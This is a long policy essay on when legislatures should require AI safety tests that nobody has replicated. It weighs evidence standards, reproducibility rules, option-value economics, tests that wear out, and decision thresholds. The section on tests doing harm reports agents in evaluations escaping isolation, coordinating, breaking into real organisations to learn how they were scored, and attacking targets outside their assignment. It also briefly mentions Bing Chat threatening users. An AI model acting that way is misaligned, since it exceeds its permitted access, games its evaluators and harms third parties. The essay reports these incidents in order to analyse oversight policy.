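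Seeking consensus can also distort the findings. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that IPCC reports concentrate on expected outcomes, where scientists can agree on numbers, and play down extreme ones. This would be a serious flaw in a report on AI, because experts disagree most about the extreme risks that many of the bills address. A legislature could instead commission a policy Delphi, which is designed to bring out disagreements. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes one with 29 European experts, including a first round to identify the AI governance issues they disagreed about most.

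### The argument over evidence-based policy

Some scientists think weak agreement is a reason for lawmakers to hold back. In 2024, Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 15 others called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They wanted evidence of the risks to meet a high standard before policymakers adopted "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, responded that requiring a high standard of evidence for all regulation would lead governments to systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased.

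Part of the bias comes from companies deciding what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published a report explaining what went wrong. Harms also differ in how easy they are to measure. Researchers can easily count a model's openly racist answers, for instance, but have more trouble detecting subtle associations. And a system can work well until it fails disastrously, as the space shuttle Challenger did after nine successful flights. A legislator who waits for evidence of harm will therefore hear most about harms that are familiar, easy to measure and not too embarrassing for companies to disclose.

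Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing information.

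They propose 15 goals of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would register their most advanced models, describe them and their intended uses, assess the risks, commission outside assessments and publish plans to reduce the risks. They would also monitor models after release, report serious incidents, and document their security, computing resources and shutdown procedures. Authorities would get the full documents and the public would get redacted versions. Courts could compare a developer's practices with those of its peers. The remaining goals are to label AI-generated content and protect whistleblowers.

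Casper and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call these goals "fully risk-agnostic". A developer can register a model without deciding which dangers are real, but an outside assessor has to choose what to look for and how. A required test is a process rule while the developer only has to run it and report the result, but it becomes a substantive rule once a bad score prevents release. By Casper and colleagues' own reasoning, uncertainty about the test is a reason to require the report now and a possible reason to postpone the pass mark.

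The two camps have since moved closer. In the journal *Science* in July 2025, Bommasani, Li and 18 other researchers proposed policies that would generate evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release and require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public. Governments would also track harms after release, with clear rules on who must report what. Researchers who tested models in good faith would get legal protection, because deliberately getting around a model's safeguards can break the developer's terms of service. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such protection in an open letter in 2024.

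The *Science* group also wants governments to strengthen defences that would help whether or not AI makes an attack easier, such as checks by companies that sell biological materials. It asks policymakers to help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

Most of these proposals resemble the 15 goals. The *Science* group wants to encourage testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require it. Neither asks a legislature to write a particular unreplicated test into law. A bill's opponents therefore can't fairly cite the *Science* group as opposing all early regulation, nor can its supporters cite Casper and colleagues in favour of a fixed pass mark.

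### Tobacco, fossil fuels and what the industry knew

Casper and colleagues make their sharpest accusation by asking readers to guess who made three statements calling for more evidence before the government acts. A cancer doctor made one to Congress about smoking in 1965, and the physicist Fred Singer made another about climate change in 1990. The third comes from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and others opposed SB 1047. Casper and colleagues also quote a comparison of NeurIPS in 2019 to a health conference funded by tobacco companies, which raises a difficulty for Bommasani's plan.

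The similar wording shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that Lofgren was misusing it. Tobacco companies spread doubt about a harm already supported by strong evidence. The US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and the companies' own research pointed the same way. Oil companies likewise misled the public about climate change while their internal reports anticipated severe harm from it. The *Science* group cites both histories as abuses of evidence-based policy, so supporters of early regulation aren't the only ones who make this point.

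Nobody has shown that AI companies hold comparable proof that their models help people make weapons, or that they are hiding it. The companies often publicise the dangers, as several did in 2025 when they announced extra safeguards against biological misuse. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) accepts this limit to the tobacco comparison, which she otherwise finds instructive. She also offers a cynical explanation for the publicity: companies may exaggerate the risks so that governments will depend on them for solutions. If she is right, commercial interests could distort the evidence in either direction, and an alarming statement from a developer deserves the same scrutiny as a reassuring one.

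Outside researchers usually need the developer's cooperation to study a leading AI model in depth, whereas epidemiologists could study smokers, and climate scientists could measure the atmosphere, without permission from cigarette or oil companies. A lack of independent evidence of harm is therefore less reassuring for AI than it would be for tobacco. The analogy with tobacco is poor evidence that AI is as dangerous as smoking, but it does support requiring AI companies to disclose what they have found.

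### Making reproducibility a condition of regulation

Some governments have told regulators to favour evidence that others can check. In the clearest American example, the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule on 6 January 2021 about the science behind its regulations. Under the rule, which lasted less than a month, the agency would give "greater consideration" to studies of how harm varies with exposure if the underlying data were open enough for independent validation (EPA 2021). The agency's head could exempt particular studies.

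Defenders of the EPA rule had a reasonable case. Environmental rules can cost companies and consumers a lot of money, and a mistake in an important study could go unnoticed for years if nobody outside the original team can examine the data. EPA administrator Andrew Wheeler argued that the public had "a right to know" the scientific basis of regulations. The agency pointed out that the rule didn't force anyone to release personal or confidential business information.

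Under the rule, the agency could still give a study less weight because that information was missing. Much of the research on air pollution uses medical records that scientists have promised to keep private. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program criticised the rule for limiting the agency's ability to use the best available health data. States, counties and cities also challenged it in court, arguing that the agency could discount a study solely because its data weren't public.

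Independent checking doesn't always require publishing the data. In the Six Cities Study of 1993, Harvard researchers used confidential records to link fine-particle pollution to higher death rates. The Health Effects Institute, a research body funded jointly by the EPA and the car industry, later organised a reanalysis by outside scientists who had access to the data. In 2000 these scientists reported that the main results held up.

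A federal court in Montana struck down the EPA rule on 1 February 2021, and the agency formally removed it in June (EPA 2021). The court decided the case on the agency's legal authority, so it never ruled on whether the policy was good for science.

The idea returned in May 2025 with President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which cites a "reproducibility crisis" and falling public confidence in scientists. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), defines gold standard science as, among other things, reproducible, transparent, falsifiable, clear about uncertainty, open to negative results and free of conflicts of interest. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours limited government, welcomed the order in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility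 crisis*.

AI researchers would have trouble objecting to the list, since many AI evaluations fall short of it. Critics object more to the order's premises and to who applies the standard. *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from the Federation of Associations in Behavioral & Brain Sciences (FABBS), calls some of the order's assumptions debatable and notes that trust in scientists, though lower than before the pandemic, had recently risen. The order makes a senior appointee in each agency responsible for handling alleged violations, and critics fear that political appointees could use ordinary scientific uncertainty to dismiss findings they dislike.

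The order binds federal agencies, so it doesn't stop Congress from requiring an unreplicated test. But if an agency had to approve AI tests, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, it might have to show that the tests met these standards unless Congress said otherwise.

For AI, a strict reproducibility condition would let a developer weaken the case for regulating its model just by refusing to share the model or the test materials. Regulators would also have to discount some of the most realistic biosecurity tests, which nobody can safely publish. A fairer rule would allow confidential checks like the one on the Six Cities Study, and would hold a developer's claim that its model is safe to the same standard as a regulator's claim that it is dangerous.

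### Telling a real dispute from a manufactured one

An official will rarely know enough to decide a technical dispute, but can find out a good deal about the people having it, starting with their funding. Martin Casado, who wants regulators to understand AI's marginal risks before writing new rules, is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in AI companies. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 2024 article's 17 signatories had company ties that it didn't disclose. The *Science* article does list its authors' company ties.

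Funding can't settle the matter, though, because industry money is almost everywhere in AI. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for big technology companies or received funding from them. An association of developers also partly funded the laboratory trial of novices. It is more useful to ask whether a funder could have blocked publication and whether researchers without a financial interest raise the same doubts. Such researchers do raise them about biosecurity exams, which suggests that the dispute over those exams is real.

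Officials can also ask both sides, before the next experiment, what result would change their minds. An opponent of the virology exam might name a trial in which a current model tripled novices' success rate. A supporter might agree to drop the exam if two large trials found that its scores didn't predict laboratory success. If an opponent would accept nothing short of an actual attack, or a supporter can't name any result that would count against the exam, the two sides probably disagree about how much risk to tolerate, and more research won't resolve that. The same is probably true if someone asks for more evidence, gets it and then asks for a different kind. Casado's standard is reasonable in principle, but officials can apply it only if Casado says how large a marginal risk would justify a new rule.

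Critics' access to the evidence matters as much as their motives. Those who have never seen a developer's test materials may have good reason to doubt its results. The official should find out whether they asked for the materials and how the developer responded. If they turned down a fair offer of confidential access, their doubts deserve less weight. But if the developer refused them access, it can't fairly dismiss their criticism because they haven't run their own experiment.

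## Deciding whether to require a test now or wait

A legislator may conclude that a dispute over a test is genuine and won't be settled before the bill comes to a vote. The legislator then faces the evidence dilemma, in which acting early can entrench a bad rule and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues say the dilemma arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess.

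In their 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues mention two kinds of policy that might help. One triggers protections when new evidence of a risk appears, and the other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Both usually depend on tests, so neither helps much when the test itself is disputed.

### The case for waiting

The investor Martin Casado thinks regulators should wait until they understand AI's marginal risks. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) defines a marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. His example is the worms that spread through the early internet. He thinks the existing rules for computer systems are enough until someone identifies a comparable risk from AI. He also warns that a bad rule can make people less safe, as he believes compulsory backdoors in phones would.

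Casado supports this with two predictions that he says failed. Many people thought GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was too dangerous to release, but much more powerful models had since been used for years with little effect on security threats. People also expected deepfakes to distort the 2024 US presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful example.

These are good reasons to distrust confident forecasts, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is still about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Casado's standard also has no time limit, so a government could follow it indefinitely while the evidence stayed unclear.

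Casper and colleagues quote a different argument from *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because we "have no past data to calibrate our predictions." They want policymakers to avoid firm commitments based on speculative estimates. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they add that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They still want governments to reduce the uncertainty.

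Their objection is a serious problem for the FRONTIER Act, which would have verifiers weigh a model's benefits against the probability of catastrophe. It matters much less for a duty to run a test and report the result, because nobody has to estimate a probability. The lack of past data also prevents anyone from showing that the probability of catastrophe is low.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which governments restrict any activity that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that this principle rules out every option, including regulation, because regulation has risks too. For instance, holding back a model that might help an attacker could delay a medical discovery. But Sunstein accepts a narrower kind of precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate,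 as long as governments consider its downsides. Opponents of early testing can therefore cite him against banning every unproven model, but not against all precaution.

### The case for acting early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments could control it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, people have come to depend on it, and control is slow and expensive. He gives the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

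This example also shows what can go wrong with an early mandate. A legislature that acted on the best evidence of the time might have required every car to pass a dust test. It would have kept its power to regulate cars but used it against the wrong danger. Collingridge drew a more modest lesson from the dilemma, that governments should prefer decisions they can easily correct.

People are quickly coming to depend on AI. By early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Some decisions about AI also can't be reversed. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep the parameters that make it work. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an economic model of regulating potentially harmful research, treats research as irreversible because people can't unlearn what it teaches them, such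 as how to build a bomb.

Another reason to start early is that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) expect that governments will be too late to respond proportionately if they start only when the danger is unmistakable. They would have governments collect information, run evaluations and build expertise now, but put off most restrictions on AI, because they think governments predict technology badly. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once.

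They would spend almost without limit on this, even on a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted. That follows only if there is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone who doubts that possibility could still support a smaller programme.

Reporting alone costs little. Winter and Bullock compare the burden of one proposed federal rule to about five companies each sending an email every few months. A law that also requires companies to run the tests they report could cost far more.

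### Which choice is easier to undo

Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what preserving it is worth. They showed that preservation has extra value if people may learn more later, because people can still develop the land then but can't undo the development.

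In an invented example, a dam would be worth 60, and the wild valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. Without more information, building the dam is better, because the valley's expected value is only 50. Now suppose a one-year study would reveal the valley's value, and the delay would reduce the dam's value to 55. A government that waits for the study has an even chance of keeping a valley worth 100 or building a dam worth 55. The average is 77.5, which is better than the 60 from building at once. If the study would reveal nothing, waiting would just reduce the dam's value from 60 to 55.

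The extra value is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. All three seem to favour testing an AI model before its developer publishes the parameters. A developer that postpones a release from March to June can still go ahead with it, but it can't take back parameters it has already published.

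However, laws can also be hard to undo. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* points out that governments rarely repeal regulations, which makes it valuable to wait before adopting one. Money spent on compliance may also be impossible to recover. The OECD gives the example of a fishing fleet, which is hard to convert to another use if the investment turns out badly. A developer that builds a laboratory for one required test would have the same problem if the test proved invalid. It might then defend the test anyway, because the expense would keep smaller competitors out.

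A law can also cause harm by preventing something useful. Winter and Bullock argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing pollution from other fuels. Their estimate depends on how many reactors would have been built under lighter rules, which nobody can know. If it is even roughly right, the regulation led to many deaths, a harm as irreversible as that of an accident.

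A legislator has to compare how easily each commitment in a bill could be reversed. Repealing a duty to publish test results would leave few lasting effects. Bans and specialised laboratories are harder to reverse, and nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model.

Learning doesn't always favour precaution, either. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, modelled people who consume a good in two periods and learn something about its toxicity in between. Total exposure is C = δc₁ + c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the amounts consumed in each period and δ is the fraction of the first amount that is still toxic in the second. The damage is C times an unknown toxicity. The researchers asked whether people who expect to learn more should consume less in the first period than people who don't.

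They found two opposing effects. People who will know more later can make sacrifices then, when they know whether sacrifices are needed, so they can consume more now. But they will also consume more later if the news is good. This makes their future exposure more variable, which gives them a reason to be careful now. The second effect is the larger one only if

prudence > 2 × absolute risk aversion

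For a utility function v, which describes how much people value each level of consumption, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′ and prudence is −v‴/v″. Prudence measures how much more people save when their future becomes less certain. With the utility functions economists use most, the condition holds only if relative risk aversion is below 1. Someone at exactly 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve their wealth, and someone below 1 would accept it. Many economic studies assume a value of 1 or more, and above 1 the prospect of learning becomes a reason to take less precaution now. Also assuming that people can't undo their past consumption made little difference to the result.

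Gollier and Treich's later review, *Option Value and Precaution*, concluded that precaution on these grounds has "a weak economic basis". A danger may still be large enough to justify early action whether or not anyone expects to learn more. But a legislator can't defend requiring a test early, or waiting, just by saying that scientists will know more in a few years. Arrow and Fisher's argument is strongest for all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to publish a model's parameters.

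### A model of a technology that might prove disastrous

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to AI. They modelled an economy in which each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to be disastrous, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how advanced the technology is, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

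People in the model learn about the danger by waiting. If μ is the estimated probability that a disaster will ever happen, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then for as long as nothing happens the estimate changes at the rate

−λμ(1 − μ)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster would take an average of 20 years to occur. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

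The best policy in the model is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the others follow gradually. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%, so a more promising technology should spread more slowly.

This odd result assumes that damage grows with the technology's abilities and ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and that half the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman also discount the future at 4% a year, so the future loss is inversely proportional to the gap between 4% and the growth rate. That gap is 1.4 percentage points at the lower growth rate and 0.2 at the higher one, so the same annual damage counts for seven times as much at the higher rate. The "60 years" is therefore much less reliable than the general case for going slowly.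 If potential damage is smaller than the technology's output, though, faster growth is a reason to adopt it faster.

The model's most important assumption for a testing law is that people learn at the same speed whatever they do, because using the technology teaches them nothing extra and nobody can run a test. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. They also note that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. A test that worked would be a reason to adopt AI faster. The model gives legislators a reason to slow the spread of AI where the damage could be large and permanent, but no reason to choose a particular test.

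The model also gives governments a reason not to let companies set the pace of adoption. Firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors can be better than having no regulation.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a policy closer to a testing law. The regulator either releases an AI system at once or first tries it in a restricted setting, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In their model, this gives the best outcome for society. But the trial has to be informative, and a legislator can't assume that a test nobody has replicated will be.

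### A worked example

A simpler calculation can show what the timing depends on. Suppose a required test has a 50% chance of being valid, and a replication that would settle the question takes two years. A valid test prevents 100 units of harm a year. Running the test costs the equivalent of 20 units a year, whether or not it is valid. An invalid test also causes 10 units of harm a year by leading people to trust models they shouldn't.

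A valid test is therefore worth 80 a year, and an invalid one loses 30. The expected gain from requiring the test now is (0.5 × 80) − (0.5 × 30), or 25 a year, which comes to 50 over the two years of the replication. A government that waits gains nothing during those years. Afterward, both governments require the test if the replication succeeded, and neither does if it failed, provided the one that acted early drops the test at once. Requiring the test now is therefore better by 50, even though the test is as likely to be invalid as valid.

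A government that acts early may not drop the test if it proves invalid, though. If r is the probability that an invalid test stays in force for another five years, the expected cost of keeping it is 0.5 × r × 5 × 30, or 75r. Acting now is better only if 75r is less than 50, which means r must be below two thirds. The table also gives the probability that the test is valid at which acting and waiting are equally good.

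| Chance that an invalid test stays in force (r) | Net gain from acting now, if validity is 50% likely | Chance of validity needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 27% |
| One third | 25 | 41% |
| Two thirds | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −25 | 57% |

A legislature can require a test that is probably invalid if it is sure to remove the test should it turn out to be bad. If it would certainly keep a bad test, the odds that the test is valid need to be somewhat better than even. The way the law is written affects the chance that a bad test is removed, so whether to require a test now or wait depends partly on drafting.

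The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the harm from false reassurance is 40 a year instead of 10, the loss from an invalid test rises to 60 a year, and the early gain over two years falls from 50 to 20. The loss from lock-in would then be 150r, and acting now would be better only if r were below about 13%. Test results that appear only in a technical report may reassure few people, while an official certificate could reassure millions.

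The example also favors waiting, because it assumes that the cautious government adopts a valid test as soon as the replication succeeds. If passing the law takes another two years, that government loses a further 160 whenever the test is valid, or 80 on average. Acting early is then better for every value of r, since its advantage is 130 − 75r. Legislators who worry that a bad law would be hard to repeal should therefore also consider delays in passing a good one.

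### When a test wears out first

The example also assumes that the test will still be useful in two years, but some AI tests aren't useful for that long. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, about 14 months later, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6%. Epoch had corrected and shortened the set in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but QbitAI also reported that Epoch considered the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

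Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026, 30.16% in July and 62.7% in September. The September model scored 99.9% when it ran inside software with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. So whether the test had become too easy to be useful after six months depended partly on the software around the model.

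An exam on dangerous knowledge can wear out in the same way, and it may do so before anyone can replicate it. If a test stays useful for 14 months and replication takes 24, the replication will arrive ten months too late, and the same thing may happen with the next test. If this keeps happening, a government that insists on replicated tests will never have one it can use. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, waiting then has no option value, because the government learns the results too late for them to affect its decision.

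A fixed test would also wear out after it became law, which weakens this seemingly decisive argument for acting early. With the earlier numbers, a test that lasts 14 months produces an expected gain of about 29. Once worn out, it might do as much harm as an invalid test, which is 30 a year, so keeping it in the statute for about another year would cancel the gain. A worn-out test of dangerous knowledge would probably flag every new model, and officials would have to hold back all of them or start ignoring the test.

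The same thing can happen to a law's definition of the models it covers. Winter and Bullock argue that SB 1047's $100 million threshold for training costs would have been more or less obsolete by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. That figure leaves out much of what DeepSeek spent on research, but SB 1047 probably wouldn't have covered the model anyway, because its training was also far below the bill's threshold for computing power.

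Some tests stay useful for more than a year. Bengio and colleagues call AI's abilities "jagged" because systems that answer expert science questions could still fail to count the objects in a picture or recover from simple mistakes in a long task. Their evidence predates December 2025, and models have improved since. Even so, in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that AI agents had done all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results.

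A test score can jump suddenly even when models are improving steadily. If most of the test's problems are about equally hard, models can quickly go from solving almost none of them to solving almost all. Between August 2025 and September 2026, Epoch's broad index of AI capabilities rose by about 16 points a year, close to its earlier trend of about 14, while scores on the mathematics set rose from one end of the scale to the other.

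Legislators should ask how long tests stay useful in the field they want to regulate. A written biology exam may soon become too easy for models, while the protocol for a trial of novices in a laboratory may stay useful for years, because models must improve much more before nearly all the novices they help succeed.

### When the test itself does harm

In 2026, models under test reached real computer systems several times. The largest known case was OpenAI's July evaluation, in which agents broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations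 going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

These incidents make it harder to argue that the risks are hypothetical. Ordinary software doesn't break into another company to learn how a test is scored, so a legislator could reasonably see the break-in as the kind of marginal risk that Casado wanted someone to demonstrate. The incidents also provide some of the data that Narayanan and Kapoor said was missing, although a break-in is weak evidence about the probability of a much larger catastrophe.

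The incidents are poor evidence that any particular test is valid, though. The most important facts about the July evaluation emerged in the investigation afterwards, and a law that required only the final score might not have revealed them. Requiring every developer to run the same kind of test could also cause more incidents, because testers deliberately ask models to do dangerous things, sometimes with safeguards off and powerful tools available. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's most experienced testers, and a broad mandate would bring in developers with much less practice.

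Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations. If a law had required those evaluations by a fixed date, the company would have had to choose between breaking the law and running tests it no longer considered safe.

Waiting to pass a mandate wouldn't have prevented any of these incidents, since the companies were already running the tests voluntarily. Without testing, the same behaviour might first appear among customers, where fewer people would be watching for it. Testers can also reduce the danger by using simulations. In September, The Next Web reported on a British government test in which an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. An older OpenAI model did so in 6.3%. The test was entirely simulated, so no real organisation was attacked. But a model may be more likely to recognise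 a simulation as a test.

Accidents can change the answer in the worked example. Suppose each year of testing brings a 2% chance of an accident with a loss of 500, which averages 10 a year. A valid test is then worth 70 a year and an invalid one loses 40, so acting now gains 30 over the two years instead of 50. The loss from lock-in is 100r, so acting early is better only if r is below 30%, down from two thirds. Before requiring a hazardous test that no one has replicated, a legislature therefore needs to be much more certain that it could withdraw the test.

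## Matching the strength of evidence to the legal consequence

The harm a bad test does depends on the legal consequences of its result. A wrong score probably does little harm if a developer only has to publish it, but it can do a great deal if release depends on it. A legislature can therefore accept weaker evidence for a test with mild consequences than for one that can stop a release.

### From publication to a ban

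The mildest legal consequence is that the developer must publish the result, as under California's SB 53, and readers judge it for themselves. Asking for a replication before publication would be largely self-defeating, because other teams can't repeat a test they haven't heard about. The main reason to ask for more evidence is that readers may take a poor test seriously.

A law can also require further testing after a worrying result. The first test can then be fairly crude, because it only has to identify models that need a better test, but that better test has to exist. If the crude test flags every new model, as written biology exams might, developers will have to pay for the better test every time and the crude one will add nothing.

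The next step up is added safeguards, such as filters on biology questions and limits on who can use a model. Several developers added them in 2025 based on inconclusive evidence, and a developer can loosen a filter once better evidence arrives. The argument for requiring stronger evidence is that filters also block legitimate researchers, and the resulting delays to discoveries are hard to count.

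A delay keeps the model from all its users. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, for example, would impose delays that expire after 45 days. If the purpose of a delay is to allow time for a replication, it makes little sense to require the replication first. But developers replace leading models within months, so a long delay can use up much of a model's commercial life. An official who orders one should be able to say what somebody will learn during it.

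The case for independent replication is strongest for a ban, because a ban has no end date and people lose all the model's benefits if the test was wrong. But replication may take a year or more, long enough for a developer to publish the model's parameters. Delaying the release can cover part of that time.

This order won't always hold. A small developer might prefer a month's delay to paying for a $1.9 million laboratory trial, and a safeguard that blocks a specialised biology model's main use is close to a ban.

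### Publishing the results of a poor test

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argues for starting with the mild consequences. It says governments would be right to require developers to analyse their models and report what they find even if current evaluations were "no better than junk", because later rules need that evidence. It accepts that junk tests would make substantive safety requirements unreasonable. But it doesn't think the tests are junk, and it wants a law against releasing a billion-dollar model without any safety evaluation.

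The argument works well for most of the group's examples, including cybersecurity spending, chip use and whistleblower protections, which a company can report without running a safety test. It works less well for test results. If scores had no connection to danger, a government would learn nothing about danger by collecting them. A reporting duty should therefore cover test methods as well as scores, so that the government learns how developers test their models and outsiders can use the descriptions to show that a test is worthless.

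The main objection is that published results have effects even if no official acts on them. Business customers may avoid a model with a poor safety score, so its developer loses sales without a chance to contest the test. A good score may reassure the public, especially if people assume that a government wouldn't require a worthless test. The size of these effects for AI is unclear, but they are a reason to control how companies present results.

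Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes a template for this. For each kind of harm, a developer would report how many independent trials it ran, how many produced the harm, how high the true rate could plausibly be, and which conclusion the test was large enough to support. Developers already have most of the basic counts but seldom publish them. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the number of harmful cases and the number of trials.

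### How likely the danger must be

Officials can make two mistakes with any restriction: imposing it on a safe model, or failing to impose it on a dangerous one. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected cost of restricting is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong restriction, and the expected cost of not restricting is p times the cost of a missed danger. Restricting is the cheaper choice when

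p > cost of a wrong restriction / (cost of a wrong restriction + cost of a missed danger)

If a missed danger would do four times as much harm as a wrong restriction, the official should act once the probability of danger passes one in five. Kaur applies the same rule to a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should allow a release only if the probability of danger is below 1/101, or about 1%.

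Each legal consequence has its own threshold of evidence, because restrictions differ in how burdensome they are and how much harm they prevent. The numbers in the table are invented. For each measure, the loss from a missed danger is the harm that the measure would have prevented.

| Consequence | Cost if the model is safe | Harm prevented if it is dangerous | Probability of danger needed | Probability needed if the harm is ten times larger |
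|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Further testing | 2 | 40 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Added safeguards | 8 | 60 | 12% | 1.3% |
| Delay | 25 | 75 | 25% | 3% |
| Ban | 100 | 100 | 50% | 9% |

These thresholds compare each measure with doing nothing, so an official also has to check whether a milder measure would be better. In the table, a ban causes a loss 75 greater than a delay does if the model is safe, and prevents only 25 more harm if it is dangerous. The ban is better than a delay only if the probability of danger is above 75/(75 + 25), or 75%.

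People who want early restrictions usually have something like the last column in mind. They reason that if a model might contribute to a pandemic, even a small probability justifies safeguards or a delay. Their opponents can reply that anyone could justify restricting anything this way by imagining a large enough disaster. The rule doesn't help resolve this disagreement, because an official has to supply both the probability and the costs.

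Science can help estimate the probability, but how bad each kind of error is depends partly on values. In a chapter on lie detectors, a National Research Council committee concluded that elected officials or people they appoint should decide how to weigh the two kinds of error. An engineer who chooses the pass mark for a safety test makes the same decision, usually without saying so. A legislature could instead state in the law roughly how many wrongly delayed models it would accept to stop one dangerous release.

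### What a flag and a pass are worth

Suppose a regulator tests 50 models, of which five are dangerous. The test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On average, it flags four dangerous models and 4.5 of the 45 safe ones, so about 47% of flagged models (4/8.5) are dangerous. It passes one dangerous model and 40.5 safe ones, so about 2.4% of passing models (1/41.5) are dangerous.

Before the test, each model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. Under the lower set of harms in the table, that justified further testing but not safeguards. After the test, an official can justify delaying the flagged models but not banning them. For the other models, the official can publish the results and take no further action.

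If the test really detects only 40% of dangerous models, three of the five pass, and 3/43.5, or about 6.9%, of the models that pass are dangerous. This is nearly three times what the official believes and high enough to justify further testing. A flagged model would still have a 31% chance of being dangerous, so the official would be right to delay it. The unnoticed error affects the models that passed, which nobody is investigating.

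If the harms were ten times larger, an official would want to delay any model with more than about a 3% chance of being dangerous. Before the test, all 50 models exceed that threshold. If the test detects 80% of dangerous models, passing it lowers a model's chance of being dangerous to 2.4%, and the official can release the models that passed, with added safeguards. If the test detects only 40%, even the models that passed should wait. Developers who expect their models to be safe therefore have a good reason to want somebody to validate the test.

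Replication could establish two of the numbers in this example, the 80% and the 10%. Separate teams would have to run the test on models they already knew to be dangerous and others they knew to be safe. Repeating it on the same 50 models would show only whether the flags were consistent, because nobody would know which five models were dangerous.

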